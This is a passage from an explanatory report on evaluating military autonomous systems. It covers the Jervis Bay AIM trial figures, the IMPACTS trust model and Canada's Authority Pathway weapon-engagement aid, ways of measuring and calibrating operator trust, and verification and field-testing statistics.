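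Keeping newcomers away from the real vehicles was sensible, but the published figures therefore cannot show how a newly trained operator would cope with live machines, where sensors fail and radio links drop out in ways that simulators may not reproduce.

| Measure | Published result | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 22 components from 14 organisations in all five countries | How often components or links failed |
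| Vehicles under one operator | 17, of which six were live | How many needed attention at the same time |
| Mission completeness | Above 92% on average | Which tasks the operators left undone |
| Response time to intruder events | 100.5 seconds, with a spread of 28.3 | What started and stopped the clock |
| Response time to the commander's queries | 69 seconds, with a spread of 45 | The number of queries |
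| Accuracy of answers to queries | Above 95% | How serious the wrong answers were |
| Expert opinion of AIM's value for future operations | Six of seven saw "great value" | The seventh expert's reasons |
| Trust | "Varied somewhat" | The scores |

The strongest evidence from the trials is for integration. Fourteen organisations in five countries had written software that ran as one system and controlled real air, sea and ground vehicles, which is difficult even within one country. However, successful integration does not show that a system is safe to use. The British equivalent, MAPLE, also worked well at Jervis Bay, yet Smith and Biggs rated its demonstrator at only 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. They add that the demonstrator did not meet operational requirements for availability and resilience, and that suppliers had to operate their own components.

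Controlling 17 vehicles was a large step up from needing at least one person for each, but 11 of the 17 were not live, and the number is a poor measure of how hard the operator had to work. In experiments with MAPLE, a team of four ran more than 20 vehicles, but Smith and Biggs note that some needed little attention because they were travelling to distant areas. Vehicle counts have since grown. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports performance data from two trained commanders who worked in shifts during a DARPA field exercise in November 2021. The results supported the team's earlier impression that one person could supervise a very large mixed swarm. Anyone deciding whether to approve such a system would find it more useful to know how many vehicles can go wrong at once before the operator misses something important.

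The response times are hard to interpret without knowing how far away the intruder was detected. In 100.5 seconds, a boat travelling at 20 knots covers about a kilometre, which is acceptable if AIM detects it three kilometres from the jetty but not at 800 metres. Pongracic and colleagues do not define the spreads they report, but if these are standard deviations and the times follow a bell curve, about one intruder response in six took longer than 129 seconds. The spread of the query response times is large compared with their average, so some answers probably took around two minutes. Still, more than 95 per cent of the answers were correct, which suggests that operators generally knew what their vehicles were doing. This is better evidence of awareness than the experts' own ratings of it, which were also high.

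If mission completeness means the share of tasks that operators finished, an average above 92 per cent implies that fewer than 20 of the 245 tasks in the simulated trials went unfinished. Pongracic and colleagues report that workload was acceptable and that operators shed some lower-value tasks, as good operators should under pressure. But an average calculated this way does not show how important the unfinished tasks were, and it would be the same if one of them had been to stop an armed boat.

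The figures' main limitation is that they include no comparison with a crew doing the same 35 tasks at ordinary control stations, or with AIM running with the recommender switched off. They therefore cannot show whether AIM made anyone faster. All seven experts thought that it could reduce response times, but this was their opinion on something the trials could have measured. The answer isn't obvious, because the MAPLE experiments compared a high level of autonomy with a more realistic one, and Smith and Biggs report no statistically significant difference in overall performance. They attribute this partly to operators being more comfortable with the lower level, and they also found problems with the interface.

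There is no published failure rate either. The team had planned to count violations of plans and policies and to measure the accuracy of weapon engagements, but neither figure appears in the public results. The figures may have been good, bad or too sensitive to release. Six live trials were also too few to show that serious failures are rare. Even with none, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of a serious failure in any given trial would run from zero to about 46 per cent. The published descriptions of the scenarios do not mention jamming or deception, so it is unclear how AIM would perform against an opponent who attacks the control system.

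Six of the seven experts saw great value in the AIM concept for future operations, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. With so few experts, the exact 95 per cent interval for the share of similar experts who would agree is wide, running from about 42 to 99.6 per cent. The lower end is the share *p* at which six or more favourable answers out of seven would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, found by solving 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷ = 0.025. The upper end comes from solving 1 − *p*⁷ = 0.025. This calculation treats the experts as a random sample who answered independently. The seven had watched the same live trials and may well have discussed them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. They were also judging the concept, and could have seen great value in it while having doubts about the prototype.

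The outcomes the team claimed to have demonstrated also call for some caution. They include small teams controlling large fleets, an architecture for making systems work together, the integration of technology from the five nations, and faster decisions. While the exercise was still under way, Australian Defence Magazine printed almost the same list, partly in the same words, as the outcomes the organisers expected. The organisers may simply have achieved what they set out to do, but the results support the claims about integration much better than the claim about speed.

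Testing can lead to more specific conclusions than this. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer, who had all worked on the original IMPACT, describe an evaluation of a task manager for teams that control uncrewed vehicles. They found that operators had to open individual tasks to reach critical details, so they redesigned the display to show these details at the top level. Engineers can use a finding like this to decide what to change, then check in the next evaluation whether the change helped.

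The trust ratings from Jervis Bay are harder to act on. Pongracic and colleagues report only that ratings of trust and human-autonomy teaming varied somewhat, and suggest that this was probably because the system was immature, the experts had a limited understanding of it, or both. If AIM was immature, experts who gave it low ratings may have been right, and the engineers should improve it before anyone tries to raise the experts' trust in it. Any experts who misunderstood it need more training. To tell these cases apart, the team would have to compare each expert's trust with how well AIM performed in the situations that expert saw.

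## Measuring and calibrating operators' trust

Trust is best documented in Canada's part of the Jervis Bay trials. The scientists behind the Canadian weapon-engagement aid have explained what they think makes a machine worth trusting, how they applied those ideas to the aid's design, and what they asked the experts who used it.

### The seven elements of the IMPACTS model

Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) argue in *IMPACTS* that trust in highly autonomous machines should resemble trust between people, which depends on both capability and integrity. Hou and Ho work at Defence Research and Development Canada, and Dunwoody serves in the Royal Canadian Air Force. Their model is named after the initials of the seven elements they say a machine must exhibit to earn trust.

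Intention means that the machine pursues the same goal as its human partner and makes this clear. Their example of failure is the Boeing 737 Max, where the automation attempted something other than what the pilots wanted. Measurability means that people can observe what the machine does and look for patterns. A guard can't see into the patrol vehicle's software, but he can count how often the vehicle skips the north corner. Performance covers consistency, a low error rate, and doing what the designers intended and the operator expects.

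The remaining elements are adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. An adaptive vehicle changes its behaviour when the mission, the surroundings or the guard's workload changes. Communication must run both ways, so that the guard can enter a warning that farm workers will arrive at six and the vehicle can report a broken camera. Transparency lets the guard see why the vehicle left its route. Security means that the vehicle keeps behaving as designed during an accident or an attack.

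Some of these elements can conflict. A vehicle that adapts more may be harder to predict. For transparency, Hou and colleagues want machines to explain their reasoning, but for security they recommend explaining how users are protected without describing the inner workings, since too much detail might reduce trust. The model has no weights or thresholds to settle such conflicts, and they accept that designers need more detailed instructions. They also define trustworthiness at one point as the machine's *perceived* capability or integrity, which confuses it with trust, as Chance's definition does.

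### Three levels of transparency

Hou and colleagues base their account of transparency on Chen and colleagues' situation-awareness-based transparency model. The model has three levels, one for each stage of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next.

At the first level, the display shows the machine's current status, actions and plans, for example that the patrol vehicle is driving to the north corner. The second level adds the machine's reasons, such as movement on a camera there. The third adds predictions and uncertainty, for example that the vehicle should arrive in 90 seconds and that the software estimates a 60 per cent chance of a real intruder. This level seems the most useful for calibration because it can show the guard when to doubt the machine, provided that the 60 per cent estimate is accurate.

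Hou and colleagues report that Chen's team found participants trusted an autonomous system more when its interface presented all three levels. Helldin found in 2014 that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty also improved trust, but increased workload and decision time. Those increases matter to operators as busy as the experts were in the simulated trials. Both findings concern how much people trusted the system, and people can trust a system more without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

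### The Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement

The Authority Pathway is an aid that takes drone crews through the process of engaging a target and records which steps they have completed. It was developed in response to several trials at Defence Research and Development Canada in which crews lost track of the situation during an engagement and the mission failed. Crews may also have poor knowledge of the law of armed conflict and of their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when they may use force.

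Hou and colleagues divide the process into ten steps. It starts once the crew has found a person of interest and kept that person as a potential target. The crew completes a checklist to confirm the identification, notifies an outside tasking authority and requests permission to use force. If the authority agrees, the crew estimates the likely collateral damage while planning the engagement. It then reports that it is ready and requests permission to release the weapon. The crew needs this second approval before it can mark the target with a laser, if necessary, and fire. Someone has to keep the target in view throughout, and the crew assesses the damage afterwards.

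If the authority refuses either request, the aid returns the checklist with the missing or inadequate items flagged, so the crew can correct them and ask again. If the mission changes, for example because friendly troops come under fire while the crew is observing a suspect's daily routine, the aid generates a new checklist with the rules that now apply. Each user sees a version suited to the job.

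| View | User | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared awareness | Everyone | See which steps are complete, without changing anything |
| Crew | Sensor operators and intelligence analysts | Complete checklists, open further detail, request actions and set reminders |
| Crew commander | Normally the pilot | Also validate checklists and submit both requests for approval |
| Tasking authority | The outside official, or someone playing that role in an experiment | Review checklists, flag faults, and grant or refuse permission |
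| Experimenter | Researchers | Record events and comments for review afterwards |

Hou and colleagues match these features to the seven elements. For instance, the display of the next step shows intention, and the changing checklists show adaptivity. For transparency, they cite the status board, which shows why a step has stalled. For security, they cite an automatic check that blocks a strike that would break the rules stored in the software and suggests an alternative, such as a non-lethal response.

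The match between the model and the aid is loose in places. The automatic check may well prevent a mistake by the crew, but Hou and colleagues also present it as protection against deliberate cyber-attacks. An attacker who hid a group of civilians from the aid's data could cause the check to pass a strike. It is also unclear how much the model shaped the aid. Hou and colleagues write that the design followed the model's principles, but they cite analyses for the aid from 2016 and 2017 and still called the model new when they published it in 2021. The team may have already made some of these good design decisions for other reasons.

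### What the experts rated in 2018

For the Jervis Bay trials, the Canadian team built the aid into AIM, the shared control system. The aid tracked the vehicles' capabilities, monitored which ones AIM was evaluating for an engagement, and checked whether the planned effect, lethal or non-lethal, was permissible.

The seven experts completed a trust questionnaire twice, once after operating AIM in a simulated trial and once at the end of the exercise. They rated the whole system from 1 (low) to 7 (high) on reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security, and added comments. The trust ratings that Pongracic and colleagues described as varying somewhat presumably came from this questionnaire. Neither they nor Hou and colleagues print the scores.

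The questions would have limited what the scores could show. Reliability meant the ability to carry out missions and tasks as specified, and dependability meant the ability to be relied upon to do the same, so an expert might well have given both the same score. Safety meant operating without harmful states, which is difficult to judge after a one-hour simulation. The questions also omitted intention, measurability, communication and transparency, so even perfect scores would have left four of the IMPACTS model's seven elements untested.

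The team could not score the Authority Pathway separately because the exercise combined too many prototypes, so its evidence for the aid comes from debriefings and questionnaires after each trial. Four of the seven experts named the aid among AIM's top three strengths. One called himself a "massive fan", and another judged it the most trustworthy part of the system. The comment that it "doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission" may be the most informative, because it describes a safeguard that works whether or not anyone trusts it. Testers could check that safeguard by trying to fire without approval.

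Hou and colleagues concluded that the exercise assessed their model only indirectly and that the model needs further validation. Hou later wrote in *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* that the same exercise had "validated" the concept and its seven dimensions, but the earlier conclusion fits the evidence better.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Researchers can ask operators about their trust, watch what they do or record how their bodies react. Each of these measures has weaknesses, which supports Spayne's (2023) recommendation, in *What Does Trust Mean in the Context of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems?*, to combine psychology with engineering.

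| Measure | What testers record | Main advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Operators' own ratings, usually after a task | Cheap, and comments can reveal reasons | One rating averages over good and bad moments |
| Observed reliance | Which recommendations operators accept, check or override | Shows what people do when it matters | A busy operator may accept advice without trusting it |
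| Physiological signals | Heart rate, sweating or eye movements, for example | Continuous, with no interruption | Fear of the enemy can raise the pulse as much as doubt about the machine |

An American field trial shows how quickly performance can change. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, describes live-fire gunnery with armed uncrewed vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Twelve soldiers from one platoon took part, eight of them as operators and gunners for the uncrewed vehicles. The researchers combined measures of trust within the team with the crews' gunnery scores. One crew scored 0, 5, 94, 0, 100, 100 and 0 in its seven engagements. If the crew's trust followed those swings, a single questionnaire at the end would have missed the changes. The scores also reflect both the soldiers' skill and the vehicle's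 performance, so a crew whose trust matched its scores perfectly might still trust the vehicle too much or too little.

Observed reliance gives the clearest numbers if testers know which recommendations were right. For example, software on the air base might label each of 100 contacts as an intruder or as harmless, and the operator would either accept the label or choose the other one. If 90 labels are right, the operator might accept 88 of those and 7 of the 10 wrong ones.

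| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 88 | 7 | 95 |
| Operator rejects | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The operator over-relies on the software in 7 of the 10 cases where it is wrong and under-relies on it in only 2 of the 90 where it is right. His trust looks fairly well calibrated if we compare only the share of labels he accepts, 95 per cent, with the software's accuracy, 90 per cent. His final decisions are right 91 times (88 + 3), just one more than if he had accepted every label. He does show some discernment, since accepting 95 labels at random would let through an average of 9.5 of the 10 wrong ones.

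The over-reliance figure is based on ten errors, so its exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. Better software makes errors harder to observe in a test. If the labels were right 99 per cent of the time, testers would need about 1,000 contacts to observe ten errors. They could plant extra errors, but operators who noticed them would have good reason to trust the software less, and the test would no longer measure their trust in the original software.

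A low acceptance rate doesn't prove distrust either. Suppose that the software labels boats as hostile, and that accepting a label means firing. Let *p* be the probability that the label is right, *C* the harm done by firing on a harmless boat and *D* the harm done by holding fire against a hostile one. Firing does less expected harm only if (1 − *p*)*C* < *pD*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *C* is 20 times *D*, *p* must exceed 20/21, or about 95 per cent. An operator who correctly believes that the labels are right 90 per cent of the time has perfectly calibrated trust, yet he should hold fire and look for more evidence every time.

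### Calibrating trust during a mission

Researchers want to correct misplaced trust before it causes harm, not just record it afterwards. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) write in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* that calibrating trust has long been a main way to improve human-machine teams, but that it requires assessing trust in real time.

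Hou later proposed a trust management system to do this. Software would estimate the operator's trust from his general attitude to machines (measured beforehand), his state during the mission, and differences between how he expected the machine to behave and how it did. It would compare this estimate with the trust the machine deserves and choose a response if the gap passed a threshold. In Hou's example, a robot arrives late because it lost its satellite signal and had to navigate by a slower method. It apologises, explains the cause, promises to warn the operator earlier next time, and suggests manual control until the signal returns.

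The difficult part is estimating how much trust the machine deserves. Hou's design starts with the operator's perception of the machine's trustworthiness, then corrects it using the machine's self-assessment. A robot can detect a lost satellite signal, but the patrol vehicle whose camera fails against the low sun may register an empty field and rate itself highly. Nobody on a mission can immediately look up the right answer, as testers can in an experiment. The example also concerns lost trust, but an operator who trusts a failing machine too much may be more dangerous. Hou leaves building and testing a prototype to future work.

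Canada's Department of National Defence is funding university-led research into a real-time system that "measures, maintains, repairs, and calibrates trust". Its *Cognition and trust* challenge, which closed to applicants on 17 June 2026, offers each research network up to C$1 million until March 2028, out of an expected total of C$4 million. Each network must combine at least three organisations and be led by a Canadian university, and the department suggests including experts in both psychology and machine learning.

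The challenge requires the trust management framework to be fully independent of the autonomous system it serves. The department says this is to avoid depending on foreign technology and suppliers, but independence could also reduce the problem of machines that rate themselves. An outside monitor with its own camera might detect the person the patrol vehicle missed. But without access to the vehicle's software, the monitor may not be able to determine why the vehicle made a mistake.

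The networks must test their ideas, but they can do so in simulation. According to the applicant guide, the Department of National Defence will not provide equipment, facilities, information or personnel, apart from an adviser for each network. Unless researchers recruit military operators some other way, they may have to rely on civilian volunteers, who may judge a targeting aid quite differently from an experienced crew.

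### When trust rises but the machine stays the same

Designing for trust could persuade people to rely on a machine that is no better than before. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) points out that armed forces need trust from the personnel who use the machines, from the public and from allies. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) describes trust within armed forces as underdeveloped and discusses how to close "trust gaps", although it calls the subject significantly under-researched. Some of those gaps may be justified caution if nobody has measured how well the machines perform.

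The table below uses invented figures to illustrate what could go wrong in the air-base example. The software still makes ten errors in 100 contacts, and only the display changes. The persuasive display presents every label with confidence, while the informative one shows how uncertain each label is.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions |
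|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 7 | 70% | 2% | 91 |
| Persuasive | 90 | 9 | 90% | 0% | 91 |
| Informative | 86 | 2 | 20% | 4% | 94 |

With the persuasive display, acceptance rises from 95 to 99 per cent and the operator would probably report more trust. But he doesn't make more correct decisions, and all nine of his mistakes now come from following bad advice. With the informative display, acceptance falls to 88 per cent, but he makes three more correct decisions. A team that judged the displays by trust ratings alone might choose the worse one.

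The objection therefore counts against using higher trust as evidence of success, though it is weaker against the IMPACTS model as a whole. Performance is one of the model's seven elements, and better communication can improve what a person and a machine achieve together even if the machine stays the same. The apology from Hou's late robot might restore trust without making the robot more punctual, while an earlier warning and the offer of manual control would help the operator complete the mission.

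The Authority Pathway has a similar mix of features. It makes the system safer by blocking strikes that lack permission, but its clear status board, which experts liked, could also make a crew less careful. A crew used to seeing an alert whenever civilians are near a target may take the absence of an alert as proof that no civilians are there. Researchers could test this by removing some alerts in a simulation and recording how often crews with and without the aid notice the civilians.

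### Roff and Danks on autonomous weapons

Calibration works only if a machine's past performance is a fair guide to its future behaviour. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) question whether soldiers can trust autonomous weapons on that basis. They describe one kind of trust that depends only on judgements about predictability or reliability, which people can place in any artefact, such as a rifle or a truck. Interpersonal trust, they write, also requires some understanding of the other party's values and dispositions.

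Roff and Danks's slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, limit the discussion to weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, respond to changes in context and make plans that go beyond the immediate goal. They expect such weapons in the near future. They also distinguish autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning, so a weapon could behave unpredictably even if its software never changes after it leaves the factory. For example, an armed patrol vehicle that makes a new plan for every attack may do something on its hundredth patrol that it never did on the first 99. Roff and Danks conclude that predictability will not be enough for weapons like this, and that soldiers will need something closer to the trust they have in each other.

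How much a soldier needs to understand about an armed vehicle depends on what he has to predict. He may not know which way it will turn, but he could still be confident that it will never fire beyond the fence. If engineers can specify and verify such limits, he does not need to understand the vehicle's values. The case for understanding those values is stronger when the limit itself requires judgement. "Never fire on a civilian" is much harder to enforce in software than a line on a map, because the vehicle must first recognise who is a civilian.

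*Principles into Practice*, which cites Roff and Danks, answers that transparency can help operators understand how a weapon makes decisions and so develop interpersonal trust. It also points to JSP 936, the British defence policy on AI, which requires continuous assessment throughout a system's life. Such assessment would help with predictability, but knowing how a weapon reached a decision may reveal little about what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

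Other writers disagree with parts of the argument, though not necessarily in reply to it. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, holds that people can trust AI without attributing intentions or morality to it, but that good performance alone isn't enough and armed forces must also adapt their organisation, command structures, culture and leadership. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) accepts that unreliability affects how, when and where commanders may use a weapon, but denies that it supports a blanket conclusion about all autonomous weapons. This seems right, since a weapon too unreliable to use in a town might be acceptable against missiles over open sea.

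McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, observes that the idea of relying on trust is almost absent from regulatory debate. States talk about control instead, meaning people's capacity to keep a system's behaviour within sufficiently tight bounds. Control reduces how much people have to trust the weapon's judgement, but they still have to trust the means of control. For example, a commander who confines an armed vehicle to a base relies on the software that enforces the boundary. Engineers can specify what that software must do and try to prove that it does so.

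## Testing and proving behaviour before a system is fielded

Driving an armed vehicle round a base for a month would give its commander some confidence that it stays inside the boundary, but would show little about how it behaves in conditions that did not occur that month. Engineers therefore also gather evidence before field trials, from written requirements, mathematical proofs and simulation, and use the trials to check whether that evidence holds in the real world.

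In May 2015 the Pentagon turned this approach into a research strategy, the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), written by the Autonomy Community of Interest's working group on testing. The strategy concluded that testing every state and every input was no longer achievable. The group wanted to move much of the effort from final trials to the design stage, and to record results so that later testers could reuse them. It answered concerns about fielding machines without exhaustive tests by pointing out that ordinary software is not tested exhaustively either. It also repeated the Defense Science Board's admission that the autonomous technology then in service had bypassed formal testing because of the urgent demands of recent wars.

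### Requirements that a machine can fail

A requirement is useful to testers only if they can tell when the machine has broken it. *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024) uses the term "oracle" for whatever determines this. For a traffic light, the oracle can be as simple as "after yellow comes red". For the patrol vehicle, it could be "no wheel crosses the line round the fuel store". "Respond sensibly when protesters crowd the gate" would not work as an oracle, because two competent testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether the vehicle had done so.

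Many real requirements resemble the one about the protesters. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that they are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. The 2015 working group listed the lack of verifiable requirements as its first gap, and ten years of research have evidently not closed it.

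Other requirements are clear but impossible to check directly. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) sets out the views of a working group of the IEEE, an international engineering association. One example is a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers have to break this down into requirements for the sensors, software and controls, which they can check separately.

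Suppose the patrol vehicle is allowed to fail to stop for a person in at most 10 of every 10,000 encounters. Its designers might allow the camera to miss 8 people and the brakes to fail twice, and require the software to order a stop whenever the camera reports someone. The chance that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the parts' separate chances of failing, so together they meet the target. But this breakdown leaves out the case where the camera detects the person but places him ten metres too far away. Leahy and colleagues warn about problems like this at the boundaries between a machine's perception, decisions and actions.

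### Proving the decision logic

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design meets its specification. In theorem proving, engineers build the proof with interactive software. Model checking is more automatic. Engineers describe the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, and a program searches every sequence of moves for one that breaks a requirement.

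Suppose the patrol vehicle drives out from the gate along a road with four stretches, and stretch 4 is a closed zone because of a fuel store. On each stretch the software reads the vehicle's position from satellite navigation. If the reading is 3 or higher, the vehicle returns to the gate and starts again. Otherwise it drives on to the next stretch.

Engineers can write the requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The safety requirement is **G** ¬(*x* = 4), which means that the vehicle's true position *x* is never 4. A second requirement, **G F** (*x* = 3), means that the vehicle will keep returning to stretch 3, so that nobody can rely on that stretch being unwatched.

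If readings in the model are always right, the search is short. The vehicle goes from stretch 1 to 2 to 3, turns back and repeats the trip, so both requirements hold. If a reading can be wrong by one stretch, the checker finds a counterexample: the vehicle reaches stretch 3, reads 2 and drives into the closed zone. The engineers could make the vehicle turn back at a reading of 2 instead. It would then never enter stretch 4, but with accurate readings it would never reach stretch 3 either.

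| Vehicle turns back at a reading of | Largest navigation error in the model | Can it enter the closed zone? | Will it always return to stretch 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | No | Yes |
| 3 | One stretch | Yes | No |
| 2 | One stretch | No | No |
| 2 | Two stretches | Yes | No |

The safety proofs in the first and third rows are both correct, but neither shows how large the navigation error will be on the base. An opponent who falsifies satellite signals may be able to make the error larger than any in the table. The model also assumes that the vehicle can stop on command, which may not be true on ice. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model unknown aspects of the surroundings, and that many autonomous systems maintain an internal model of the world, which nobody knows how to verify.

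The number of possible states also limits formal verification. A thousand positions, eight headings, ten speeds and a hundred battery levels already give 8 million states. Adding twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the gate is open, raises the total to more than 8 trillion. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, formal verification also may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. It therefore seems most promising for small, separate pieces of software that enforce a simple rule, such as keeping the vehicle out of the closed zone.

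### Analysing learned components

The example treats satellite navigation as a reading with a limited error. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar idea to TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. From a picture of the taxiway, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

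The researchers model the controller and the aircraft's motion as discrete states, and mark a state as an error if the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far. They handle the network through assumptions about its outputs. They can then show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if the network behaves as assumed, but testers still have to find out how often it does.

Another study of TaxiNet, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), reports some of the few published figures from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. The researchers connected a toolkit called VerifAI to a flight simulator, searched for conditions in which the aircraft failed, diagnosed the causes and fixed some of them by retraining the network. The rate at which TaxiNet met its specification rose from 55 to 86 per cent.

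This removed more than two-thirds of the failures, but the researchers judged that a failure rate of 14 per cent was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. If each taxiing run has an independent 86 per cent chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. Both failure rates also depend on the mix of weather, light and starting positions in the simulator, so they could be quite different at another airfield.

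Assured Autonomy's first phase, which included 18 months of research and development, also tested real vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a small test aircraft that detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered round it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely. HRL Laboratories worked on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, and used computer-checked proofs for some of its learned software. One part of the software separated laser-scanner points on the ground from all others to help the vehicle avoid obstacles. A third group had an underwater vehicle inspect equipment on the seabed without a map of the area.

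DARPA reports significant improvements in all this but gives no figures, so it's impossible to tell how often the aircraft stopped in the obscured runs. The researchers' proof concerns only laser points, so the software could satisfy the property they proved and still treat a person lying in long grass as part of the ground. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment.

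A later paper from the programme, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), tries to quantify such claims. It estimates the uncertainty in a learned component's performance, then uses a structured argument to relate the component's properties to those of the whole system. The second step matters to the base commander, who needs to know how often intruders get in, not just the camera's error rate.

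### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can run far more trials in simulation than on a range, and can include events too dangerous to stage. But a mature system may fail so rarely that testers find no failures even in thousands of randomly chosen runs. Litton and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School adapt the cross-entropy method to search for these rare failures.

In the basic method, the program generates random scenarios, scores each one, shifts the probabilities towards the features of the highest-scoring scenarios, and repeats. For the patrol vehicle, the score might be higher the closer an intruder came to the fence before the camera detected him. The sun might average 30 degrees above the horizon in the first thousand scenarios. If it averages only 12 degrees in the hundred highest-scoring ones, it will be low in many more of the next thousand, and after a few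 rounds the program will be simulating mostly dawns and dusks.

A search like this exaggerates how common failures are. To correct for that, testers weight each failure by *f*/*g*, where *f* is the scenario's probability in ordinary service and *g* is its probability in the search. They then add up the weights and divide by the number of runs. Suppose 400 of 10,000 runs fail, all in scenarios that the search produced 50 times as often as they occur in ordinary service. The estimated failure rate is (400/50)/10,000, or 0.08 per cent.

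Litton and colleagues look for the boundary between right and wrong behaviour as well as for failures. They train a classifier on runs from both sides of the boundary, and it can then judge new, unlabelled behaviour. They tried this on driverless-car software in a simulator. The classifier could be a useful substitute for an oracle when engineers can't put the rule for correct behaviour into words, but it is itself learned, so someone has to check that it gets the boundary right.

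A search can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce. A simulator that left out reflections from wet roads would not have predicted what happened to the driverless cars in South Korea in 2014. Adversarial testing, in which software plays the enemy, has a similar weakness because its assumptions about an adversary may not represent real threats, as the Department of Defense guidebook notes.

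### Mixing live and simulated tests

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment and simulation in one event. "Live" means real systems in real places, "virtual" means simulated systems and surroundings, often with people taking part, and "constructive" means computer models of whole systems. On the air base, the real vehicle could drive along the real fence, supervised by a real guard, while computer models supplied 20 more vehicles and a crowd at the gate. The scientists at Jervis Bay used a similar mixture when they put 17 vehicles, six of them live, under one operator.

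The guidebook suggests starting mostly with constructive elements and adding people and hardware as the system matures. Testers can also put the software on a cheaper machine first. Software for a combat aircraft might begin with simulated physics, move to a small uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, and then fly on the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter, before it goes on its intended aircraft.

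These tests are useful for showing how operators cope with large numbers of vehicles and whether the parts of a system work together. How much they show about sensors depends on the stage at which simulated data is added. If testers insert a simulated intruder after the camera software has processed the picture, the test can show how the vehicle responds to an intruder but not whether its camera would have detected one. Testing on a substitute machine is also limited, because the final machine may turn more slowly, shake its camera more or lose radio contact sooner.

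### How many field trials are enough

Field trials expose the whole system to real weather, mud and people, including whatever the modellers forgot. Their weakness is that they are few. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough successes in a row that such a rate would produce them no more than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

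*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which testers round up to the next whole number.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at ten minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | About 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 21 days without a break |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 208 days without a break |

A team that sees one failure needs 473 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, compared with 299 if it sees none. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

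Six failure-free trials, the number of live trials at Jervis Bay, leave an upper bound of about 39 per cent on the failure rate. (The 46 per cent given earlier is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is wider.) By the same reasoning, meeting the requirement from Leahy and colleagues for fewer than one accident per million hours would take about 3 million accident-free hours of testing, or 342 years for one vehicle driving day and night. A hundred vehicles could do it in about three and a half years, but by then they would in effect be in service. Leahy and colleagues also object that collecting enough real-world data means using unverified systems for a long time.

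The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent conditions in service, and both are hard to arrange. If a team drives the vehicle past the same mannequin 299 times on one dry afternoon, the runs share the same light, temperature and road, and may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent trials. Varying the conditions helps, but the team has to guess how often each will occur in service.

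An adversary makes that guess much less useful. Suppose the vehicle's weakness against the low sun causes a failure in one test run in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. The vehicle then has about a 22 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 trials. If it passed, the testers would correctly report a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but that figure means little once an intruder knows about the fault. The failures would not be independent either, because the intruder can exploit the fault repeatedly and every vehicle with the same software is likely to share it.

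Trial numbers are still useful, because most failures probably have nothing to do with an enemy. A vehicle that often drives into ditches is unfit for use whether or not an enemy is present. But testers also need people or software to try hard to defeat the system, and any failure they find deserves attention, even if it would be rare in ordinary service.

### The 2025 guidebook

American test officials spent the decade after the 2015 strategy collecting methods. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, says its developmental testing office sponsored workshops on autonomous systems in 2015, 2019 and 2022. The guidebook followed in September 2025. It is guidance, written mainly for independent government test teams, and is to be updated as methods develop.
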